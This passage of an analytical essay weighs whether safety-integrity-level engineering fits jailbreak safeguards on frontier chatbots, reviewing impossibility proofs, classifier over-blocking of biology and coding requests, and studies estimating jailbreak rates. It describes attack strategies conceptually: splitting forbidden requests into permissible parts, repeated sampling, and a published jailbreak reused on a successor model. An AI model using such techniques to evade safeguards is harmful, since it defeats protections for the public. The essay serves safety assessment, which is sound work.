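Anthropic replied that the standard applied to Fable 5 "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". That is true if no developer can meet the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong, because someone who thinks the newest models are too dangerous to sell might welcome a halt.

The rule might also have been narrower than Anthropic suggested. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. Only models at that level would have had to satisfy the government. But the exemption wouldn't have lasted long, because capabilities were rising quickly. Anthropic released a more capable successor in September, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

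A ban on release also does not restrict development. Mowshowitz argued that companies would keep training stronger models and use them internally, which he considers more dangerous than public release. To prevent that, a government would need a different rule with much more intrusive monitoring.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

The claim that nobody can build a jailbreak-proof model is worth taking seriously only for models that are useful and have a dangerous ability. It is false for models in general, because a model that declines every request has no jailbreaks.

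Wolf, Wies and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), proved that if training leaves a model any chance of a bad behavior, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. In a simplified version of the argument, let w be the bad component's share at the start, and suppose each passage of the prompt is k times more likely under the bad component. After n passages:

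Odds of bad behavior = w/(1 − w) × kⁿ

If w is one in a million and k is 10, the odds are even after six passages and about 1,000 to 1 after nine. If training makes w a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more passages.

The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It covers the model alone, without a classifier in front of it or a monitor that closes the attacker's account. It shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and an attacker would still have to find it.

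Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that deciding whether a text carries a forbidden meaning is undecidable in general, so no filter can always get it right. A filter that blocks everything it cannot settle may miss very little, but it would also block a great deal of harmless text. They also described how an attacker might get around even such a cautious filter by assembling a forbidden answer from parts that are all permissible.

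A third result concerns filters that have much less computing power than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no such filter can tell some harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is relevant in practice because classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, to keep costs down. However, a developer could pay for a larger filter, and the proof doesn't establish that any particular commercial model is vulnerable in this way.

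There is no proof that a given hosted service must have a jailbreak that somebody can find. The other evidence that jailbreaks are unavoidable comes from experience, and it is strong if jailbreaks of any kind count. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute broke every model it tested, and Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that are not universal. The evidence is more mixed for universal jailbreaks. Red teams spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding one, and FAR.AI's later search found none either. Anthropic was suitably cautious when it said on June 12 that it suspected perfect resistance was "not currently possible", and on June 30 that full robustness was "probably impossible".

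### The safety margin and the spurious trip

A developer can always get closer to zero jailbreaks by blocking more. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The storage tank could have a margin too. If the trip is set to act when the tank is 80% full instead of 95%, a sensor that reads ten points low will stop the inflow at 90% rather than let the tank overflow, but operators will see many more unnecessary shutdowns. Similarly, a minor jailbreak may get a request past the classifier but yield only the probably harmless material in the margin.

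Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model, and at launch the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Serious misuse is presumably much rarer than that. If one session in 10,000 were a real attempt at misuse and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, they would stop 500 sessions to catch that one, and the other 499 would be harmless.

The restrictions affected biology users most. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, including questions about symptoms and lab results. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverts virology, toxicology and molecular design requests, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work. Better classifiers will only partly solve this, because some legitimate and harmful requests are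 alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The new classifier that ended the June suspension also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which slightly inconveniences programmers worldwide. In return, it blocks 99 in 100 attempts to use one technique, which had revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't find.

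Process engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip, and they can calculate the trade. Take the tank's trip system, with its hidden failure rate λ of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and yearly test, and suppose that it also trips falsely once in ten years. The plant could install several identical systems and let them vote:

| Arrangement | Approximate PFD | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One system | λτ/2 = 0.0018 | One in 10 years |
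| Two, and either can stop the inflow | (λτ)²/3 = 0.000004 | One in 5 years |
| Two, and both must agree | λτ = 0.0035 | Very rare |
| Three, and any two must agree | (λτ)² = 0.000012 | Very rare |

These figures assume that the systems fail independently, which makes the second and fourth rows look better than they should. Adding a second system that can act alone makes the tank much safer but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both systems to agree greatly reduces false alarms but makes the tank less safe. The three-system arrangement does well on both measures, which is why plants often pay for it.

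A zero-jailbreak rule would count only jailbreaks, so it would reward refusals much as IEC 61508 rewards spurious trips. IEC 61508 counts those trips as safe failures, so they raise the safe failure fraction. Suppose the tank controller's fraction of 85%, which held it to SIL 1, came from 60 safe failures, 25 detected dangerous ones and 15 undetected dangerous ones. A worse design with 60 more spurious trips would have a fraction of 145 out of 160, or about 91%, which would raise its ceiling to SIL 2. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, partly remedies this weakness by having the plant's owner specify a maximum rate of spurious trips as well as a SIL.

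A blocked chatbot request usually does less harm than a refinery shutdown, because Fable users still get an answer from a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, argues that the practical alternative to being sent to Opus in 5% of sessions was using Opus all the time. That argument supports a generous margin at launch better than it supports widening the margin without limit. Over-blocking can also make people less safe. Moussouris warned that defenders won't keep up with attackers unless AI models can help them find flaws, and a user whose legitimate request is blocked can take it to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Plant operators do something similar when they disconnect a trip that keeps going off for no reason.

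### "Never" as a number

American nuclear weapon designers also work to an absolute. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission, put limits on "never" that engineers still call the Walske criteria:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
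- In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The United States had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time. At the first limit, one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, the chance that any of them would detonate in normal conditions was at most about 3 in 100,000. Over a 30-year life, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour for each weapon, about 260,000 times lower than the lowest failure rate that anyone can claim under IEC 61508. Nobody could test enough warheads to confirm such a figure, so designers rely on physical barriers, such as switches that keep electrical energy away from the detonators and components that fail early in a fire and leave the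 weapon inert.

If a government can set a maximum probability for an accidental nuclear explosion, it is hard to argue that a jailbreak is too terrible to have one. But the Walske criteria concern accidents and malfunctions. The Defense Department has separate standards for deliberate attempts to arm or launch a weapon without authority. Those standards give no probability and instead call for "positive measures" to prevent such attempts. These measures include guards, a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, and coded locks, some of which disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

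## The case that integrity levels should not be transferred

Integrity levels are controversial even for the software that controls valves and brakes. Some safety engineers think the levels mislead their users, and a few want to abolish the levels. If these critics are right, adapting integrity levels to language models would spread a method that doesn't work well in its original field. Other critics accept the levels for machinery but doubt that a general-purpose model can be assigned one.

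### Complaints from safety engineers

*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes the tempting but false argument that a system must be SIL 3 because the customer asked for SIL 3 and the team followed the SIL 3 process. The team has shown only that it followed the process. The failure rate needs its own evidence, and for software that evidence usually falls short.

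Redmill, a safety consultant, also found that standards used the term in different ways. In IEC 61508, the level reflected how much a system had to reduce risk. In a British guideline for car software, it reflected how hard the car would be to control after a failure. In a British defense standard, it combined the severity of an accident with its probability. A level for chatbots would add another meaning. Somebody also told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", but at the time only the defense standard allowed such combinations, and only under strict conditions.

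A SIL also leaves out properties that may matter more than reliability. Redmill mentions an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart. Quick recovery would have helped more than a slightly lower failure rate, and the same is true for a chatbot once a universal jailbreak has been published.

Redmill still considered SILs a useful shorthand for people who understood their limits. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, wanted engineers to abandon them. IEC 61508 recommends stronger software methods at higher levels, which makes sense only if those methods reduce failures and cost too much to use everywhere. Thomas doubted both. He cited an analysis of aircraft software written to one of the two strictest levels in aviation's own scheme. Defects varied greatly with the programming language, from one in every 6 to 60 lines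 of C to one in 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for proving programs correct. They did not differ significantly between the two levels. (Since the levels are neighbors, this can't show whether the strictest beats the loosest.)

Thomas's point about cost is weaker for language models. He knew of projects in which better methods had reduced defects and saved money, so developers could use those methods at every level. But stricter safeguards on a chatbot also block more legitimate users, which is a good reason to keep the strictest ones for the worst hazards, as a graded scheme would.

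Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, gives an example of how far a process grade and a failure rate can diverge. A team used a SIL 1 process to write 200,000 lines of code for a safety-related system. It found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. Bishop uses a formula for the highest failure rate λ to expect after testing for a time T. It assumes that N faults remained at the start and that the team fixes each one the first time it causes a failure:

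λ ≤ N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

With two faults and 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a worst case of one dangerous failure in about 1,440 hours, whereas SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000. The equipment went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even Bishop's most generous estimate was one in 14,000 hours, and he called the assumption behind it unjustified. The system was safe enough for its purpose only because it had other protection around it.

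Bishop suggested replacing the SIL for software with a target for the number of dangerous faults left in it. This would be hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody knows how to count the jailbreaks in a set of weights. The formula also assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, which is unlikely when attackers are looking for new methods.

### Missing requirements

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the probabilities themselves. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that the likelihood of an accident is "impossible to predict with any accuracy", because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. She adds that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A rigorous process can make a program match its requirements, but it won't add a requirement that everybody overlooked.

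One of her examples is the official risk assessment for the Black Hawk military helicopter. The analysts rated a loss of the flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had duplicate hardware and rigorously developed software. But any design error in the hardware would be present in every duplicate. The analysts also rated a loss of communications as unlikely, although one had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994.

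Leveson's method, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe actions by people and software even where no part has failed. On the Black Hawk, it found realistic ways for each of the supposedly improbable failures to happen. She describes her evidence as anecdotal, and it comes from projects that tested her own method, so it is better evidence of what the official analysis missed than of how well STPA works in general.

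A chatbot's safeguard can meet its requirement and still fail to prevent misuse. Suppose a developer requires a classifier to block complete instructions for making a poison, and someone collects the steps through separate questions. The classifier meets its requirement every time, so its measured failure rate is zero.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* takes the opposite view, that engineers cannot avoid a probabilistic approach to software. But it also looks for limits on the reliability anyone can claim before a system has been used extensively, and it calls some targets extremely demanding, such as the 10⁻¹² failures per hour mentioned for some railway applications. The disagreement is therefore smallest over extreme figures and largest over modest ones, such as one failure in 100. For a chatbot, a modest figure can be useful if it describes how often a safeguard failed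 in a stated test, but Leveson's criticism applies in full if someone presents that figure as the chance of a disaster next year.

### A function and a setting

Redmill objects to the term "SIL 3 component" because a component's safety depends on how people use it. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot must limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

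A language model has far more uses than a robot, and its developer doesn't know most of them in advance. It also lacks a complete specification, because its behavior comes largely from training examples. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent seem very far from engineering targets of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. They add that whether such rates are acceptable depends on the context of use, which frontier developers' frameworks largely leave out.

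The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, offers a partial solution called a "safety element out of context". A supplier analyzes a part on its own, based on assumptions about how car makers will use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysts had to cover every arrangement a car might have, such as a motor on each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back.

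This objection is decisive against giving a whole model a SIL, but less damaging to a level for one function, such as withholding help with nerve agents from members of the public. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when the concern is non-experts developing biological threats, analysts can treat the model as a publicly accessible source of knowledge. That narrows the setting considerably, since the analyst knows who can reach the service and which harm matters, although the attackers' methods remain open-ended.

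### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 permits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC addressed AI in safety functions in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is the source of the three technology classes that appear in the draft of the next IEC 61508:

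- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III covers AI for which the standards are not enough and nobody knows methods that would fill the gap.

Parts of one product can fall into different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

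TR 5469 also sorts AI by its role. The examples in the last column are hypothetical:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A classifier that blocks answers |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the classifier and alerts staff to faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that helps write a blocking filter |
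| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model that helps write a monitoring display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Refusal training that reduces how many harmful answers reach the classifier |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | A coding assistant on an isolated network |

Engineers can use Class I AI at any level under existing standards. Class II AI needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and must not learn while in use. For Class III AI at those levels, no known set of properties and methods reduces the risk enough. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

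Level C is for AI that can fail without making the risk unacceptable, so refusal training fits that level only if the classifier would keep the risk acceptable without it. A developer who needs both layers to reach a target would have to treat both as part of the safety function.

ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. Requirements can make Class II practical, but they can't do much for Class III until someone finds methods that work.

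### Who decides what is tolerable

Other critics worry mainly about who sets the acceptable level of risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over life-or-death decisions and subverted democratic processes. They write that, without agreed risk thresholds for AI, these groups have promoted risk tolerances skewed by a purported arms race and speculative existential risks.

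Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, use the term "safety revisionism" for technologists' replacement of traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They argue that this speeds up the military's adoption of AI and lowers the safety and security thresholds that AI has to meet. They expect a race to the bottom that will harm US national security.

They want safety-critical and defense AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, to comply with assurance frameworks that match established risk thresholds. Their argument therefore supports importing those thresholds, but it counts against borrowing the vocabulary without them, as a "SIL 1" label based on a chatbot's failure rate per message would do.

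The term "safety case" has already lost part of its meaning. Habli and colleagues cite a British defense standard under which a safety case covers one use of a system in one setting. Safety cases for frontier models, however, tend to consider a model's capabilities apart from any specific deployment.

"Incident" is similarly unclear in Google DeepMind's plan to keep incidents below a prescribed level. McDermid and colleagues point out that when the harm is very severe, any number of incidents above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest the target would make more sense if "incident" meant a triggered safeguard, but a reader of the policy might easily assume it meant an attack.

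The definition of tolerable risk can shift too. IEC 61508 bases it on the current values of society, while TR 5469 describes it as the risk accepted in a given context "based on the current state of the art". If every developer's safeguards are weak, a weak safeguard may match the state of the art. Redmill noticed a different problem under British law, which requires companies to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Engineers discover what is practicable during design, after they have fixed the SIL. If a cheaper safeguard appears later, the law may require more protection than the SIL does.

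Khlaaf and West's point about thresholds doesn't depend on their claim that existential risks are merely speculative, which many AI safety researchers would dispute, or on their contestable account of the industry's motives. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which approaches the subject from conventional safety engineering, also finds that AI safety frameworks give too little information about which risks are tolerable.

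### Grading a guard around the model

The main reply to these objections is that the integrity level should apply to a guard around the model. IEC 61508 already applies integrity levels this way. A chemical process may be too complicated for anyone to model fully, but the trip on the storage tank only has to detect a high liquid level and close a valve.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop this idea for AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify a claim that failures are very rare, such as one in a million demands, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the critical parts work and interact. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers shape a model's behavior experimentally and cannot see in detail how it works. They therefore recommend trusting learned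 components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can assure to a high standard.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which relies on training, testing and internal guardrails to make the AI itself behave well. They place safety arguments on a spectrum between the two, according to how much each argument relies on the AI's own behavior. Engineers had earlier used similar methods to build critical systems with off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin.

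Conventional guards would work against some of the risks from chatbots. If a model can send payments, ordinary code can refuse any above $1,000. Ordinary code can also block every account except those of verified biologists from using a less restricted version. Engineers could specify both guards completely and apply IEC 61508 to them almost as usual, because neither has to interpret what the model writes.

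Guards are also only the second choice in the order of preference that TR 5469 attributes to IEC 61508. The first is to design the hazard out, and the last is to give users information. For a language model, designing the hazard out could mean removing dangerous material from the training data. A developer who did this well might be able to use a less reliable guard, just as a plant can use a less reliable trip if its tank rarely overfills.

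### When the guard must judge meaning

A guard meant to stop a language model from helping with nerve agents has to interpret text. No instrument measures how dangerous a paragraph is, and a list of forbidden words would miss paraphrases and block textbooks. The guard is therefore usually another learned classifier.

Bloomfield and Rushby face a similar problem with self-driving cars, where a guard may need AI to detect other vehicles. They propose a chain of guards in which the first can use some AI, simpler or different systems monitor it, and the last is conventional software. This is plausible for a car because once the system has located an obstacle, ordinary calculations can show whether the car will stop in time.

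With harmful text, the conventional software at the end of the chain can't check the classifier's judgment, but it can limit the damage from a mistake. Take the 1.4% success rate per attempt that Gray Swan measured for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra. If ordinary code closed an account after ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

That is much better than the 51% chance after 50 attempts. But the code can count only the attempts that a classifier recognizes, and the limit does little if the attacker can open another account.

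Bloomfield and Rushby also say that this strategy needs well-defined requirements, because a guard can correct an error only if it can detect one. Experts can disagree about whether an answer on toxicology would help a poisoner. In TR 5469's terms, a classifier that blocks answers is at usage level A1, and if it is Class III, no known method could justify an integrity level for it. A developer might argue for Class II if the classifier covered a narrow subject and experts agreed on what it should block, but would then have to find the additional methods that Class II requires.

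Moving the level to the classifier still has advantages. The classifier has one job, so the developer can specify what it should block and test it on that alone. This largely answers the objection that a general-purpose model has no specification. The developer can also replace the classifier without retraining the main model. But moving the level doesn't make the classifier's workings easier to understand, so a numerical claim would still rest mainly on testing. McDermid and colleagues add that one AI guarding another is prone to the same failures unless the two are different models with different training data.

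Bloomfield and Rushby do not think designers can rely on recovering after a failure when the harm is irreversible, though they see a use for early warnings and records of near misses. For biological weapons, this favors restrictions that don't depend on judging text, such as limiting who can use the most capable version of a model.

### Connecting the two kinds of safety work

McDermid and colleagues want to connect safety engineering with frontier AI safety. They call work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" and work on a particular application "downstream". Upstream researchers are learning how models go wrong, while downstream engineers know how to trace a fault to a specific harm and design protection against it.

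One downstream method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply a list of prompts to each part of a design. For a pipe, they might ask what happens if there is no flow, too much flow or the wrong substance. Applied to a classifier that sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the prompts could identify these failures:

- **Omission:** The classifier lets a harmful answer through.
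- **Commission:** It blocks a nurse's question about overdoses.
- **Too much:** The system suspends the nurse's account over that one question.
- **Other than intended:** The weaker model answers a harmful request that the classifier caught.

A red team that tested only the classifier would miss the last of these. McDermid and colleagues say that adapting HAZOP to general-purpose AI still needs research, and that analysts would need software tools because they could not work fast enough by hand.

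Habli and colleagues propose using evidence about the general-purpose model, including red-team results, to support a safety case for the complete system in its setting, alongside arguments about ethical issues such as privacy and fairness. Such a case could include a numerical target without turning it into a SIL. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach. Safety cases can also become a paper exercise, a risk highlighted by the review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

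To test such arguments, McDermid and colleagues suggest that a red team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and that regulators receive both. They would leave specialized uses to existing authorities, so a maritime agency would assess AI that plans ships' voyages. National AI regulators would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, so they would have to decide how much misuse of a public chatbot is tolerable.

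## Do jailbreaks occur at a stable rate?

A numerical target is useful only if the failure rate that testers measure before release still roughly holds afterwards. For the valve on the storage tank it does, because springs corrode at much the same pace from year to year. For a language model under attack, three conditions would have to hold:

- The model and its safeguards stay the same.
- Requests keep coming from the population that the testers sampled, in the same proportions.
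- Attempts do not learn from one another, so one person's success doesn't raise anybody else's chances.

If requests are drawn at random, jailbreaks can occur at a stable rate even when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. In Ladkin's urn model, some inputs always cause a failure and others never do, yet random draws still give a steady average failure rate. But an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can keep using it, so the attacker's requests are not random draws.

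### Two safeguards that both fail 1% of the time

Two safeguards can each stop 99% of attempts but fail in different ways. The first gives every attempt an independent 1% chance of getting through, whatever technique the attacker uses. The second always blocks 99 out of a hundred possible techniques but never blocks the remaining one.

Someone attacking the leaky safeguard has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone who works through the hundred techniques against the safeguard with a gap is certain to find the one that works, after about 50 attempts on average. The safeguards differ more when the attacker wants ten harmful answers, which takes about 1,000 attempts against the leaky safeguard and about 60 against the one with a gap. Once the finder posts the technique online, the safeguard's failure rate is 100% for people who have read the post, so they need only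 ten attempts.

A red team that tried each technique once would expect one success against either safeguard. To tell them apart, it would have to repeat the attempt that worked, which would almost always fail against the leaky safeguard and always succeed against the one with a gap. A developer can fix the gap by blocking the technique that exploits it, but the leaky safeguard has no particular technique to block.

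Real models respond consistently to some jailbreak prompts and inconsistently to others. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared the scores of ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For most prompts, all ten scores were the same, but for nearly one in five, they ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

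The idea of a rate works best when the model and the wording of the request are both fixed, so that only chance varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. They compared a single answer made of the model's most likely words with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same request:

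| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer to 26% of the requests, even after 10,000 samples of each. If every request had carried at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer per sample, practically all of them would have produced one. The chance must therefore vary widely between requests.

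Jailbreak rates also depend on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A stable rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate when someone else words the same request differently.

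This spread changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts, which assumed a single probability throughout. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, they get:

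Share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests are very hard to break. Suppose 26% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts each. If every request had the same chance of being broken, about 1.3% per attempt, almost none would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. With α at 0.4, about 10% would. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) similarly concludes that the smooth curves seen on benchmarks in general come from the spread of success rates across problems.

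Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues applied the method to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for a persistent attacker. They caution that the fitted values are specific to the chosen set of requests and may change with it.

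Some of the apparent growth with repetition may come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would mistakenly mark about 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 samples per request. The grader can't have erred that often on Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged no answers for 82% of the requests, but it may have erred more often on other models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and found a success rate of 100% using a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% using a language model that judged the content of the answers, and 42% using an informal manual review.

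### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A popular model handles far more requests than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output, even if that output never appears in the test. From the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, they estimate how quickly the probability rises as prompts get rarer.

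In an invented example, the worst prompt in a typical 100 produces the harmful output once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Formally, with p for a prompt's probability and S for the share of prompts that are at least as dangerous, the most dangerous prompts should fall on a straight line:

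log S = a × [−log(−log p)] + b

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

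The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have included some very large misses. Forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a given danger level were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average. A SIL band is a factor of ten wide, so even these errors could easily put a safeguard in the wrong band.

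Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because that took little computation. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

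Newer methods need fewer samples to measure each prompt. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

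### When the test misses a kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Even if the first assumption holds, a test can miss a gap in the safeguard. If one prompt in a hundred million exploits the gap, a test of a million prompts will probably not include one, but about a hundred would get through in a deployment with ten billion prompts.

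In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built a small version of this problem. They told a model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with many moderately difficult prompts and a few much stronger ones, which made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of the strong ones about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test contains no strong prompts, its results describe only the common attacks, and extrapolating from them gives no information about the strong ones.

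The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the worst prompt had a higher probability than forecast. An offensive word is much less serious than help with a weapon, but an error in the same direction on every model looks like bias rather than chance.

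Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested them only on new sets of the same kinds of prompt used in training. The training therefore offers little assurance about a technique nobody has invented yet, which matters most for a universal jailbreak.

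In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The results varied substantially with the source of the prompts as well as the model. The paper presents the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that jailbreaks can shift the mix of inputs and make rare failures significantly more common.

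### How steady is ordinary traffic?

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, and their requests change slowly enough to support useful forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from prohibited sexual content to deceiving users about tool use, then counted again in real traffic after the model's release.

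Predicted and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' conversations between the two releases had fairly little effect.

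For GPT-5.4, an even simpler forecast did about as well overall by assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. This is some of the best evidence that failures in ordinary use occur at a roughly stable rate, at least across closely related models. But the rates drifted during a single release, often by more than they changed between releases, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time.

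This evidence doesn't extend to determined attackers. The data excluded API traffic, and automated attacks would usually reach a model through the API. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and a newly published jailbreak could quickly change that traffic.

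### From one version to the next

Old jailbreaks tend to succeed less often on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) found this pattern, especially within the same model family, when it tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. A developer who tested a new model only with last year's attacks would therefore see a falling failure rate, even if new attacks worked just as well.

The decline isn't automatic. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak posted for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked without modification on 100% of their requests. They estimated that using it took about 15 minutes. This is almost exactly the case of the safeguard with a gap, because the failure rate is 0% or 100% depending on whether the user has seen a particular post.

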